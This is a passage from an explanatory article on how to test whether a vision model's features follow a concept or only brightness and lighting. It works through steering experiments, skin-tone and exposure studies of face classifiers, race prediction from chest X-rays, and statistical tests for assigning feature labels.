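| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.8% | 73.5% | 73.9% |

The decoded pictures improved accuracy in seven of eight cases, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. With 5,000 pairs, each percentage has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so some gains are small compared with the error, but their consistency suggests a real benefit. Weakly activating examples, which take almost no effort to collect, helped more in every case.

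The benefit of decoded interventions is less clear for concept labels, which are text. In a smaller test with 200 features, the language model described each feature in one sentence and then predicted from that sentence alone. Adding decoded interventions to the strongly and weakly activating examples changed its accuracy from 67.3% to 67.1%. When the model predicted directly from the evidence, adding the interventions raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%. The pictures apparently contained details that the short descriptions left out.

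The strongest examples of one bird feature had pale tail feathers, but they could also have shared a tail pose, a prominent tail or being in flight. Amplifying the feature whitened the tail in the decoded picture, which made pose and flight less likely explanations. The intervention therefore gave a more specific interpretation than the examples did.

A whiter tail in the decoded picture could mean that the feature follows white feathers or simply a lot of light from the tail. The decoder is also another network that reads the feature, so its output is evidence about what the feature does. If the decoder learned from photographs in which bright tails were usually white, it could produce white feathers in response to a signal that only tracked brightness. A more direct test would be to photograph a white tail in shade and a grey tail in sun, and measure the feature on both.

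### How far to trust the decoder

Gu and colleagues checked the decoded pictures by feeding them back into the original model. If they had amplified a feature, its activation should be higher on the new picture than on an unaltered reconstruction. For patch features, activation changed in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases, when about half would be expected by chance. In 63.1% of the tested series, it rose steadily with the strength of the intervention. A single decoded picture is therefore weak evidence about a patch feature, so it makes sense to look for the same change in several photographs.

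Agreement was higher for whole-image features, at 87.0% for direction and 73.9% for steady increases. These features belong to a separate list of activations that collects information from all the patches. The decoder cannot take that list as input, so the team changed the patches instead. They calculated how sensitive the whole-image feature was to each patch feature, chose the patch features that were both active and influential, and steered along a weighted sum of their directions. This method may partly explain the higher agreement, because it selects a direction for its effect on the whole-image feature.

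A simpler method, dense steering, moves the patches along the gradient, the direction that raises the target feature fastest. It quickly produced large changes in illumination and appearance across the whole picture. Steering the same target with the weighted sum of patch features changed a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots and left the rest of the scene mostly unchanged. A researcher who saw only the dense steering pictures could easily conclude that the feature tracked lighting.

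The measurements suggest that the illumination change was an artefact. The table compares the two methods with changes of the same size added to the patches. The sparse version combined 256 patch features.

| Strength and method | Change in the target inside the model | Change after decoding and measuring again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, dense | 180.9 | 28.7 |
| 0.01, sparse | 50.7 | 12.6 |
| 0.03, dense | 342.5 | −18.5 |
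| 0.03, sparse | 99.8 | 33.9 |

At the higher strength, dense steering greatly raised the target inside the model, but the decoded picture activated it less than the unaltered reconstruction did. The altered activations were probably too far from those that natural photographs produce for the decoder to turn them into a sensible picture. The sparse method also lost about two thirds of its effect in decoding, but the effect kept its sign.

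Gu and colleagues report the overall pixel error of the decoded pictures, but no separate measure of brightness. Anyone using the method to study lighting should measure brightness inside and outside the altered patches and compare it with the unaltered reconstruction. Steering along random directions of the same length would show how often the decoder brightens a picture by chance. Researchers should also test the decoder on two photographs of one scene under different lamps. If it can't reproduce the difference between them from their activations, its pictures are weak evidence of whether a feature carries information about light.

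## Cases: skin tone, face brightness and race in X-rays

Researchers have used several of these tests to check whether brightness or a similar image property could explain three results from models that process pictures of people. Some gender classifiers make more mistakes on women with darker skin, a face matcher gives one group higher scores than another, and X-ray models can predict a patient's race.

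These cases concern the outputs of whole models, not single features. Like a feature, an output is one number for each picture or pair of pictures, so the same experiments work on it. But an output combines many features, and some of them may change with the light even when the output doesn't.

### Lightening and darkening faces

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that three commercial gender classifiers were much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women or for men. Skin tone was the obvious explanation, but the groups may also have differed in hairstyle, make-up and face shape.

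Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, tested the effect of skin tone by changing it while keeping the rest of the face the same. They used 1,204 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's Watson classifier gave each face a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male). It correctly classified 82.5% of darker-skinned women, 98.5% of lighter-skinned women and over 99% of men.

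They edited the photographs in YCrCb, a colour format with one channel for luminance (Y) and two for colour. The colour values of skin hardly differed between people with light and dark skin, so they changed only Y. Their simpler method, the luminance mode-shift, finds the most common Y value among the skin pixels and moves it to a new value:

Y′ = Y + δ, where δ = new mode − old mode.

The program then limits values to the range 0 to 255. For example, if the most common value is 90 and the target is 170, δ is 80. The results did not always look natural, because a single number poorly describes the spread of tones in a face.

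The other method, optimal transport, replaces the entire distribution of the skin's Y values with a target distribution. Among all images with the target distribution, it picks the one closest to the original, as measured by ‖Y − Y′‖. With a single channel, that image keeps the skin pixels in the same order from dark to bright, so the method amounts to histogram matching on the skin. The faces looked more realistic, but each took up to a minute to compute, so the team had fewer altered versions to average over.

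For each woman, they compared the original score with the average score of her altered photographs:

| Photographs and method | Score changed by 0.1 or less | Average change (95% interval) | Classification changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women, lightened by mode-shift | 86.6% | −0.013 to 0.015 | 5 of 212 became correct |
| Darker-skinned women, lightened by optimal transport | 76.6% | −0.071 to −0.003 | 9 of 212 became correct |
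| Lighter-skinned women, darkened by mode-shift | 96.3% | −0.010 to 0.001 | 0 of 296 became wrong |
| Lighter-skinned women, darkened by optimal transport | 92.1% | −0.035 to 0.016 | 2 of 296 became wrong |

Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. Their results do make it unlikely that skin luminance explains most of the gap in accuracy, but the effect is larger than it seems. The classifier had misclassified only about 37 of the 212 women, and lightening by the more realistic method corrected nine of those errors, or about a quarter. The average effect of this lightening on the score was also statistically different from zero.

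A change of 0.1 is also a poor benchmark when most scores are close to 0 or 1, as these were. Classifiers usually compute such a score by converting a number z, which can take any value, to the range from 0 to 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). z rises by 3.0 when the score rises from 0.001 to 0.02, but by only 0.4 when the score rises from 0.4 to 0.5. A small change in the score can therefore correspond to a large change inside the model, so a test of a feature should use its activation before any such conversion.

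### Why a luminance shift is not a change of skin type

Adding a constant to Y while keeping the colour channels fixed adds the same constant to red, green and blue. A brown with values of 120, 80 and 60 becomes 200, 160 and 140 after a shift of 80, so it is less saturated as well as lighter.

The shift also weakens the shading. Suppose Y is 120 on the lit side of a face and 60 on the shaded side. Adding 80 gives 200 and 140. Once linearised, these values give the lit side about four times the luminance of the shaded side before the shift and about twice after it. Lighter skin under the same lamp would keep roughly the original ratio, because both sides would reflect more light by the same factor.

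As written, the formula adds δ to every pixel, including hair and background, so it resembles a change in exposure more than a change in skin. Even a shift confined to the skin could look like stronger light on the face. The experiment therefore tests the classifier's response to luminance, and is weaker evidence of how it would respond to a person with different skin in the same room. Buolamwini and Gebru had grouped people by Fitzpatrick type, a medical scale based on how skin reacts to the sun, which is not simply a measure of luminance either.

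### Hair length

Most of the darker-skinned women whom Watson misclassified had short hair (29 of 33 in the team's count). The team sorted all the women by hair length and found these accuracies:

| | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

Short hair was more common among the darker-skinned women (72%) than among the lighter-skinned women (46%). If both had had the lighter-skinned women's mix of hair lengths, the gap in accuracy would have shrunk from about 15 points to 11. Hair length could therefore explain part of the gap, but lighter-skinned women did better within both hair-length groups.

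The team then cropped the photographs to exclude the hair. Watson could not process the crops, so they trained new classifiers on features from two face networks. With Watson's own face features, accuracy was 66.3% for darker-skinned women and 80.6% for lighter-skinned women. With features from a ResNet-50 network, accuracy was 82.5% and 97.6% at one setting, and 75.4% and 95.5% at another.

This is good evidence that a gap can arise without any information about hair. Muthukumar and colleagues also suggest that hair is unimportant, but that does not follow. A classifier trained without hair has to rely on other clues, whereas the original Watson classifier may have used hair whenever it was visible. To test whether a feature relies on hair, a researcher has to hide the hair from the same model instead of training a new one.

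In a last experiment, the researchers searched for the smallest part of each picture that a fourth classifier still labelled female. It usually included the lips, eyes and cheeks, and they suspect that the classifier learned from celebrities who wore make-up. Recolouring the lips would test the make-up explanation more directly.

### Exposure and false matches

A face recognition system compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. A false match occurs when the score for two different people exceeds a threshold and the system treats them as the same person. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the brightness of the two faces affects how often false matches occur.

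They used MORPH, a collection of 127,319 police-style photographs with controlled lighting and a plain grey background. They defined a face's brightness as the mean grey value of its skin, on a scale from 0 to 255, leaving out the nose, eyes, lips and any area a beard might cover. The average was 139 for African-American men, 144 for African-American women, 188 for Caucasian men and 191 for Caucasian women, using the collection's labels. They called the darkest 5% of all photographs strongly under-exposed, the brightest 5% strongly over-exposed, and the middle 70% middle-exposed.

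The table gives false matches per 100,000 pairs for ArcFace, a published face-recognition method, and for a commercial product. "Extreme" means that, for African-American pairs, both photographs were strongly under-exposed and, for Caucasian pairs, both were strongly over-exposed. The other extremes had too few pairs.

| Group | ArcFace, middle | ArcFace, extreme | Commercial, middle | Commercial, extreme |
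|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American women | 327 | 519 | 26 | 29 |
| African-American men | 37 | 46 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Caucasian women | 36 | 101 | 53 | 92 |
| Caucasian men | 9.6 | 26 | 9.6 | 17 |

False matches were more common at the extremes of brightness in all eight comparisons. Wu and colleagues attribute this to lost detail, since nearly black or nearly white faces are harder to tell apart. In one example, the similarity score for two different people was 0.005 in well-exposed photographs and 0.339 in under-exposed ones. False matches fell when one photograph was under-exposed and the other over-exposed. In such pairs, the ArcFace false match rate for African-American women was 136 per 100,000. The similarity score is meant to measure identity, but it partly depends on how similar the two exposures are.

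But exposure does not explain the differences between the groups. For photographs in the middle exposure category, ArcFace made nine times as many false matches for African-American women as for Caucasian women, while the commercial product made half as many for African-American women as for Caucasian women. A property of the photographs alone can't easily explain a gap that reverses when the matcher changes. However, the middle category is broad, so the groups probably still differed in brightness within it.

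### Balancing face brightness between groups

Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, studied pairs of photographs of the same woman, also from MORPH. Here a high score is correct. African-American women averaged about 0.76 and Caucasian women about 0.72, so Caucasian women were the group at greater risk of the system failing to recognise them. The team measured the gap with d′, which is usually defined as

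d′ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two groups' average scores and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. The gap was about 0.52 at the start.

Their first experiment used the median brightness of the skin in each photograph. The team calculated the difference in median brightness between each woman's two photographs, then matched each Caucasian pair with an African-American pair that had the same difference. This did not match the two groups on brightness itself, since a pair with medians of 190 and 185 could be matched with one of 120 and 115. The team then kept the pairs with the smallest differences.

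In their second experiment, the team examined the shape of each photograph's brightness distribution. A single peak often meant poor lighting. In 40% of the single-peaked photographs of Caucasian women, at least a quarter of the skin was almost white. They therefore selected pairs without such photographs.

The third experiment came closest to equating brightness between the groups. After excluding single-peaked photographs, it compared distributions across groups by their overlap,

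IoU = Σ min(pₖ, qₖ) / Σ max(pₖ, qₖ),

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of skin pixels at brightness level k in two photographs. If the shares at three levels are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in one and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 in the other, the overlap is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. The team matched each Caucasian pair with the African-American pair whose two photographs overlapped most with its own.

| Pairs selected | Pairs per group | Fall in d′ | d′ left |
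|---|---|---|---|
| Same brightness difference within the pair | 10,000 | 24.2% | 0.39 |
| Same, smallest differences only | 1,000 | 46.8% | 0.28 |
| No single-peaked photographs | 5,000 | 39.6% | 0.31 |
| Same, and at least one photograph with three or more peaks | 3,000 | 57.6% | 0.22 |
| Similar distributions in both groups | 4,000 | 32.7% | 0.35 |
| Same, most similar distributions only | 1,000 | 30.6% | 0.36 |

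Between 42% and 76% of the gap remained in these selections. The two largest reductions are also weaker evidence about brightness than they seem. In the first experiment, the improvement from 24.2% to 46.8% came from keeping only pairs whose two photographs were almost equally bright, and such pairs may also have been taken closer together in time or with the same equipment. Better balance between groups can't explain the improvement, because the groups had equal brightness differences within pairs at every sample size. With 1,000 pairs per group, d′ has a standard error of at least 0.045, so the true value could easily be 0.2 or 0.36.

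The team arrived at the 57.6% figure by measuring d′ for every type of pair and then selecting types where it was small, so the selection itself produced some of the reduction. Brightness also remained unbalanced. The median skin value in photographs with three or more peaks was 179 for Caucasian women and 137 for African-American women.

Matching the distributions between groups reduced the gap by 27% to 33%, and closer matches did not reduce it further. Excluding single-peaked photographs without any matching reduced it by 39.6%. This suggests good exposure matters more than equal brightness between the groups. Both groups' scores rose in every selection in the table, which is a practical benefit whatever the cause.

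### Race in chest X-rays

Radiologists can't normally tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but neural networks can. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), networks learned to predict patients' self-reported race. The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient from a group gets a higher score for that group than a randomly chosen patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For Black patients, the networks reached 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, and 0.96 to 0.98 when the team tested them on X-rays from a different hospital system.

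In an X-ray, a pixel's value depends on how much of the beam the body absorbs, but also on the strength of the beam and the later processing. Body and beam are mixed in the pixel much as reflectance and illumination are in a photograph. The team began with simpler explanations, by predicting race from each of them without the image:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
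| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | up to 0.65 |
| Average pixel values for different tissues | 0.50 |

For comparison, the network for mammograms reached 0.81. Prediction from chest X-rays also remained accurate within each band of body mass index, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99. These results make it unlikely that any of the recorded variables explains the networks' success. They are weaker evidence against body build in general, because body mass index is a poor measure of chest shape, which is visible in the image. A less reassuring result is that a network trained on data with equal disease distributions had an AUC of only 0.75, perhaps because balancing left fewer images to learn from.

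The team then capped bright pixels at 60% of full intensity and trained new networks on the altered images, because Black patients have higher bone density on average and bone is bright in these images. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 in one collection and 0.945 in another. The team acknowledges that traces of bone may have remained.

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports an AUC for Black patients of 0.98 at 512 × 512 pixels, 0.96 at 160 × 160, 0.79 at 32 × 32 and 0.63 at 4 × 4. At 4 × 4, the network had only 16 grey values, so even the roughest layout of light and dark contained some information about race.

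Filtering the Fourier transform gave similar results. The team numbered circles in the transform by diameter, with coarse patterns near the centre and fine ones further out. Keeping only the ring between 10 and 25 gave an AUC of 0.86 for white patients, and keeping only the ring between 100 and 125 gave 0.84. Removing everything between 10 and 150 still left 0.82. The information was also spread across the image. Networks given only one ninth of the image reached between 0.60 and 0.88, and removing any one ninth had little effect.

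The team trained a new network for each kind of alteration, so these figures show where information about race is available, but not which part of it the original network used. A network trained on whole images might rely entirely on coarse patterns, even though another network could identify race from fine ones. To find out what an existing feature responds to, a researcher has to filter the images and measure that same feature, with the usual risk that its response changes because the filtered images look strange.

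### Grey levels without the picture

Average pixel values had not predicted race, but an average leaves out most of the information in the distribution. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, used the full distribution of pixel values without the pixels' positions. For each of 298,827 X-rays, they calculated the share of pixels at every grey level from 1 to 255 and tried to predict race from these 255 numbers.

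The highest AUC was 0.77, for distinguishing Black patients from all others, but that figure may be a printing error. The same row gives an accuracy of 68.5%, whereas a neural network on the same data had an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.68, so the row's AUC and accuracy may have been swapped. For distinguishing Black from white patients, the best AUC was 0.70 on all the data and 0.74 at any one institution.

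Grey levels alone therefore predict race moderately well, though far less well than full images, which gave 0.99 in the same study. A check of average brightness alone would have missed this. A feature could also depend on grey levels in a way that average brightness doesn't reveal, so it is worth comparing its activation with the whole histogram before ruling out a low-level explanation.

The grey levels might differ because hospitals use different machines or settings for different patients. To test this, Burns and colleagues restricted the data to one scanner model, then fixed the tube voltage, which sets the energy of the beam, and limited the exposure to a narrow range. A neural network using grey levels distinguished Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.65 on the one scanner, 0.74 with the voltage fixed, 0.66 with the exposure limited and 0.62 with both controls. When they also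 limited the data to male inpatients aged 60 to 80, the AUC was 0.69. With the full images, it was 0.99 in each of the first four tests.

These settings therefore can't explain much of the prediction. Body build might explain more, because a larger body absorbs more of the beam, which changes the grey levels. Race was still somewhat predictable within each band of body mass index (AUCs of about 0.65 to 0.67), but the team does not rule out body build as an explanation.

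### View and image processing

The direction of the beam is another possible clue to race. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) explains that the best chest X-rays are taken with the patient standing and the beam passing from back to front (a PA view). In an AP view, the beam passes from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. Patients who have an AP view tend to be in worse health. If one racial group has AP views more often, a network can use the view to predict race.

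*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) supports this kind of explanation. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that it identified technical factors such as the X-ray view as major contributors to race prediction. This weakens Gichoya and colleagues' assumption that hospitals image patients the same way regardless of race. Good performance at a new hospital doesn't rule out this explanation, because hospitals may share the same imaging habits. Factors other than the view may also contribute.

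Sutariya and Petersen tested whether image processing could reduce the information about race in networks trained to detect disease. They used only frontal X-rays, both AP and PA. One method, CLAHE, divides the image into small tiles and spreads out the grey values within each, which evens out differences in local contrast. The others cropped the image to a box around the lungs or masked everything outside the lungs. Sutariya and Petersen then froze each trained network and trained a classifier to predict race from its activations.

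| Processing | Race, same collection | Race, other collection | Disease, other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |

CLAHE made no clear difference, so the information about race in these activations probably doesn't depend on the differences in local contrast that it removes. Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it lowered race prediction on the other collection while hardly affecting disease detection. But race prediction on the original collection did not fall, so cropping may have made the race classifier transfer less well between hospitals without removing much information about race from the network.

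The AUCs are also much lower than those of networks trained to predict race, and Banerjee and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients in a network trained to detect disease. The two studies differ in their choice of images, among other things, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

A network that contains information about race doesn't necessarily use it for diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much of this information in disease networks as in a network trained on everyday photographs. The same comparison is useful for features, because if a probe finds "race" or "snow" equally well in a network that never had to learn it, we learn little from the probe's success about what training for the task added. Testing whether the diagnosis depends on the information would require intervening on the activations, for example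 by ablating the direction that the race classifier found.

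## Combining the tests into a verdict

Each test so far leaves some explanation open. Matched pictures can still differ in layout, an edit can change the light along with the object, and steering does not show what activates a feature. A verdict therefore has to combine several results, and researchers can judge them more fairly if they decide in advance what each combination would mean.

### Crossing concept and brightness

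The most informative single experiment varies the concept and the brightness independently, which statisticians call a factorial design. The researcher collects four groups of pictures, with and without the concept, each bright and dark, and averages the feature's activation in each group. Let a₁₁ be the average for bright pictures with the concept, a₁₀ for dark pictures with it, a₀₁ for bright pictures without it and a₀₀ for dark pictures without it. Then

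concept effect = ½ · [(a₁₁ − a₀₁) + (a₁₀ − a₀₀)],

brightness effect = ½ · [(a₁₁ − a₁₀) + (a₀₁ − a₀₀)],

interaction = (a₁₁ − a₀₁) − (a₁₀ − a₀₀).

The four groups count equally, so unlike the raw difference in the snow example, the result doesn't depend on how often concept and brightness occur together in ordinary photographs. A regression gives the same three numbers if it codes each factor as −½ and +½. With the codes −1 and +1, which are also common, the two main effects are half as large and the interaction is a quarter as large.

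Suppose a feature with the label "lamp" has these averages:

| | Bright patch | No bright patch |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0.90 (lit lamps) | 0.20 (unlit lamps) |
| No lamp | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The bright patches in the lamp-free scenes match the lit lamps in size, position and luminance. The concept effect is ½ · (0.65 + 0.15) = 0.40, the brightness effect is ½ · (0.70 + 0.20) = 0.45, and the interaction is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50.

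The label "lit lamp" fits all four averages. Looking only at the first two numbers might suggest that the feature follows lamps and brightness about equally, but if the two effects simply added up, lit lamps would average 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.40, and they average 0.90. "Lamp" is a poor label because unlit lamps activate the feature slightly less than bright patches unrelated to lamps. "Bright patch" is also a poor label because most bright patches activate the feature only weakly.

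With n pictures per group and a standard deviation of s within groups, the standard error is s/√n for each main effect and 2s/√n for the interaction. If s is 0.3 and n is 100, these are 0.03 and 0.06, so an interaction of 0.50 is far too large to be chance. A small interaction is harder to establish, because estimating it as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many pictures.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. A lamp multiplies this feature's activation by 3.6 when there is a bright patch and by 4 when there is none, so the interaction almost disappears on a logarithmic scale. The raw scale is usually better because later layers add up raw activations. On either scale, lit lamps produce by far the strongest response.

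Two doubts about "lit lamp" remain. The feature may only need a lamp with a bright patch on it, which the researcher could check by shining a spotlight on a lamp that is switched off. The combination may also come from the SAE rather than the model. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes with six separate features. An SAE with too many units could learn nine instead, one for each coloured shape. Similarly, a model might represent "lamp" and "lit" separately while a large dictionary stores the pair as one unit. Training a smaller dictionary on the same activations would help check this.

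### Showing that brightness has no effect

Labelling a feature "chair" implies that brightness hardly matters to it. Researchers often support such claims with a non-significant test result, but a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and nearly all relied on a non-significant result.

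Suppose a "chair" feature's activation rises by 0.50 when a chair is present. A researcher halves the brightness of 25 chair photographs, and the activation falls by 0.04 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is 0.20/√25 = 0.04, so the fall is not significant. But the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.108 to 0.028, which includes a fall of 0.10, a fifth of the chair effect.

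An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The researcher first sets a tolerance Δ and then computes

t_L = (d̄ + Δ) / (s/√n) and t_U = (d̄ − Δ) / (s/√n),

where d̄ is the average change, s the standard deviation of the changes and n the number of pairs. If t_L is significantly above zero and t_U significantly below it, the effect lies between −Δ and Δ. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% interval lies inside the tolerance. With Δ = 0.05, the 25 chair photographs fail.

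Now suppose 400 photographs give an average fall of 0.02 with the same standard deviation. The fall is statistically significant, but the feature passes because the 90% interval, about −0.036 to −0.004, lies within the tolerance. Brightness affects the feature, but too little to matter. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend an extension called three-sided testing, which also tests whether an effect lies clearly above or below the tolerance. This separates features that clearly depend on brightness from those that need more photographs to judge.

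Researchers must set the tolerance before seeing the results, because afterwards it is too easy to choose one that the feature will pass. If no theory supplies a limit, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the sample they can collect could detect. With 100 people in each of two groups, that is about 0.41 standard deviations. This rule makes sense when every observation needs a volunteer, but photographs are easy to collect, and the rule would give the smallest experiment the widest tolerance. For features, it is better to set the tolerance as a share of the concept effect, such as the tenth used here.

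For pairs, the number needed is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β/2)² · (s/Δ)²,

where α is the error rate, 1 − β is the chance of passing if brightness truly has no effect, and z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. For α = 5% and an 80% chance of passing, the first factor is (1.645 + 1.282)² = 8.56. The chair experiment needs 8.56 × (0.20/0.05)², or about 137 pairs. If darkening truly lowers the activation by 0.02, it needs about 275.

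A pass applies only to the range of brightness that the researcher tested. A feature that passes at half the original light may still fail at a hundredth of it. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average, for instance if darkening raises the activation on white chairs and lowers it on black ones. It is therefore worth running the test separately for different kinds of picture, including pictures without the concept, and reporting how many photographs had a change in activation larger than the tolerance.

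### Testing many features

If 1,000 features all depended on brightness by exactly the tolerance, about 50 would still pass an equivalence test at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides the error rate by the number of features, which gives 0.005% for 1,000 features. The chair experiment would then need about 428 pairs instead of 137, so testing a thousand times as many features would take only about three times as many photographs.

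A less strict method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, limits the expected share of mistakes among the features that pass. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k · q / m,

where q is the acceptable share of mistakes. The features with the k smallest p-values pass. For example, if five features have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30 and q is 5%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so four features pass. Dividing the error rate by five would have passed only one. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and for some kinds of positive correlation between them.

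If a single feature must pass several tests to be given its label, it needs no further correction for those tests, because each added requirement makes a false label less likely. It does need the correction if passing any one of them is enough.

Features chosen for their strong concept effects tend to look weaker on new pictures, because some of them scored well by chance the first time. The researcher should therefore run the final test on pictures that were not used to choose the features, the labels or the tolerance, preferably from another source. The researcher should also report how many features failed. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a study of language models, finds many features whose automatic labels do not match their behaviour, and criticises published work for presenting the best examples without reporting how common the others are.

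### A trial run on artificial features

It makes sense to try the whole procedure on features whose true driver is known before relying on it. Räz recommends synthetic data for testing methods that look for concepts, and the SAIA benchmark served a similar purpose by using whole recognisers with planted preferences.

Artificial features are easy to make from rendered scenes, because the rendering program has a record of every object and lamp. One feature could be the luminance of a patch plus random noise. A second could be 1 when a lamp is present and 0 otherwise, and a third could be the product of that number and the luminance. A colleague can mix them with real features so that the person running the tests doesn't know which are which.

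If the procedure calls four of 50 artificial brightness features "lamp", its error rate for such features is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 19%. Other artificial features should follow a property that none of the tests covers, such as the number of vertical edges, so that the right verdict is "no label". A procedure that always picks the nearest available label would mislabel these features, though it would do well on the others.

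Success on artificial features is only a minimum requirement for the procedure, because real features are messier. Failure is more informative, since a procedure that can't detect a pure brightness feature is unlikely to detect a partial one.

### From results to labels

The table uses the example of a feature labelled "mug". "Yes" means a clear effect, and "no" means the feature passed an equivalence test. "Any" means the result doesn't affect the label. In the fourth column, another object of the same colour and brightness replaces the mug.

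| Matched images: higher with mugs? | Relighting: changes? | Recolouring: changes? | Mug replaced: changes? | Feature amplified: more "mug" answers? | Permitted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | yes | yes | "mug", and the model can use it to recognise mugs |
| yes | no | no | yes | no | "mug", with no claim about its use |
| yes | no | yes | yes | any | "mug" with a colour, such as "white mug" |
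| yes | yes | no | yes | any | a mixture of mug and illumination |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | any | a mixture of mug and brightness |
| no | yes | yes | no | no | "brightness" |
| no | yes | yes | no | yes | "brightness", which the model can use as evidence of a mug |
| any | yes | no | no | any | "illumination" |
| any | no | yes | no | any | "surface colour" |
| yes | no | no | no | any | none yet, because something else that accompanies mugs drives the feature |
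| no | no | no | yes | any | "mug", provisionally |

When a feature responds to both the concept and the lighting, its label should depend on the result of the factorial experiment. A large interaction supports a combined label such as "lit lamp". If the effects are additive, a label that lists both with their sizes is more accurate, for example "mug 0.4, brightness 0.2".

In the last two rows, the tests contradict each other. If a feature responds more strongly to mugs than to other objects in matched images, but removing a mug from a picture doesn't change its response, the matched groups probably differed in some other way. For example, the mugs may have stood on desks and the other objects on grass. If the stronger response to mugs disappears in matched images but every other test supports "mug", the matching itself may be the cause, and matching mugs to other mugs would help check this.

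The tools can also cause contradictions. If a feature changes when a generative model relights a scene but not when someone photographs the scene under another lamp, the photographs are more trustworthy. If any result needed for a row is unclear, the verdict is that the feature has no label yet.

Agreement between tests is more convincing when they could not all fail for the same reason. Räz describes this with a slogan borrowed from population biology, "truth is at the intersection of independent lies". Histogram matching and photographs under different lamps share almost no weaknesses. If the same image editor does both the relighting and the object removal, it may introduce the same error into both, such as making every picture warmer, so their agreement counts for less.

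### Night, glare and ripeness

A response to brightness or colour doesn't count against the label for some concepts, such as a lit lamp, which has to give off light. In these cases, the researcher needs to write down which differences in brightness belong to the concept and control only the others.

Night is the easiest of these cases, because night scenes are usually dark but their photographs don't have to be. A long exposure can make a street at midnight look as bright as it would at noon, and a short exposure can make noon look as dark as midnight. Day and night photographs can therefore each be bright or dark, so the factorial design works without changes. A night feature should respond to the black sky, lit windows and street lamps in the bright midnight photograph.

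Glare is harder to test because it consists of a strong contrast in luminance. There is no glare without a bright area, so one of the four groups is empty, and matching the contrast would remove the concept along with the confound. A test can still show whether brightness alone activates the feature. Suppose a headlight at night has a luminance of 5,000 against surroundings of 5, and a sunlit snowfield has 5,000 against surroundings of 2,500. A feature for bright areas should respond to both, but a glare feature should respond only to the headlight, which is 1,000 times as bright as its surroundings. The image files must preserve this difference, because an ordinary photograph may cut off both the headlight and the snow at 255, making the ratio unmeasurable.

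Ripeness concerns surface colour, not lighting, so a feature for ripe tomatoes may respond to recolouring, as a snow feature may, but not to relighting. Whether the colour is part of ripeness or just a sign of it depends on what the label means. A cook may mean soft and sweet, which a photograph doesn't show directly. Some varieties stay green when ripe, so they can help distinguish the two meanings. If the feature ignores them and responds to unripe tomatoes painted red, "red tomato" is a better label than "ripe tomato".

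### What the frog's eye detects

People can disagree about what a feature represents even when the test results are complete. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, using an experiment on frogs. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from fibres in the optic nerve while they used magnets to move small objects across the inside of a grey hemisphere in front of the eye. One group of fibres responded to small dark objects that moved into view. These fibres did not respond to straight edges or to a moving colour photograph of flowers and grass, but they responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph.

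These fibres would pass several of the tests above. Switching the general light on or off did not activate them, and they responded much the same when the light was about 300 times dimmer. Their response also hardly depended on how much darker the object was than its background, as long as the edge was sharp. Brightness and illumination are therefore poor explanations for the response. The name "bug perceivers", which Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to use, may still be too specific, because a frog will leap at any small object that moves like an insect and will starve among food that keeps still.

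The measurements are the same whether the fibres represent flies or small dark moving things. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a perceptual mistake if they represent flies, but otherwise it saw the pellet correctly, even though the pellet was not food.

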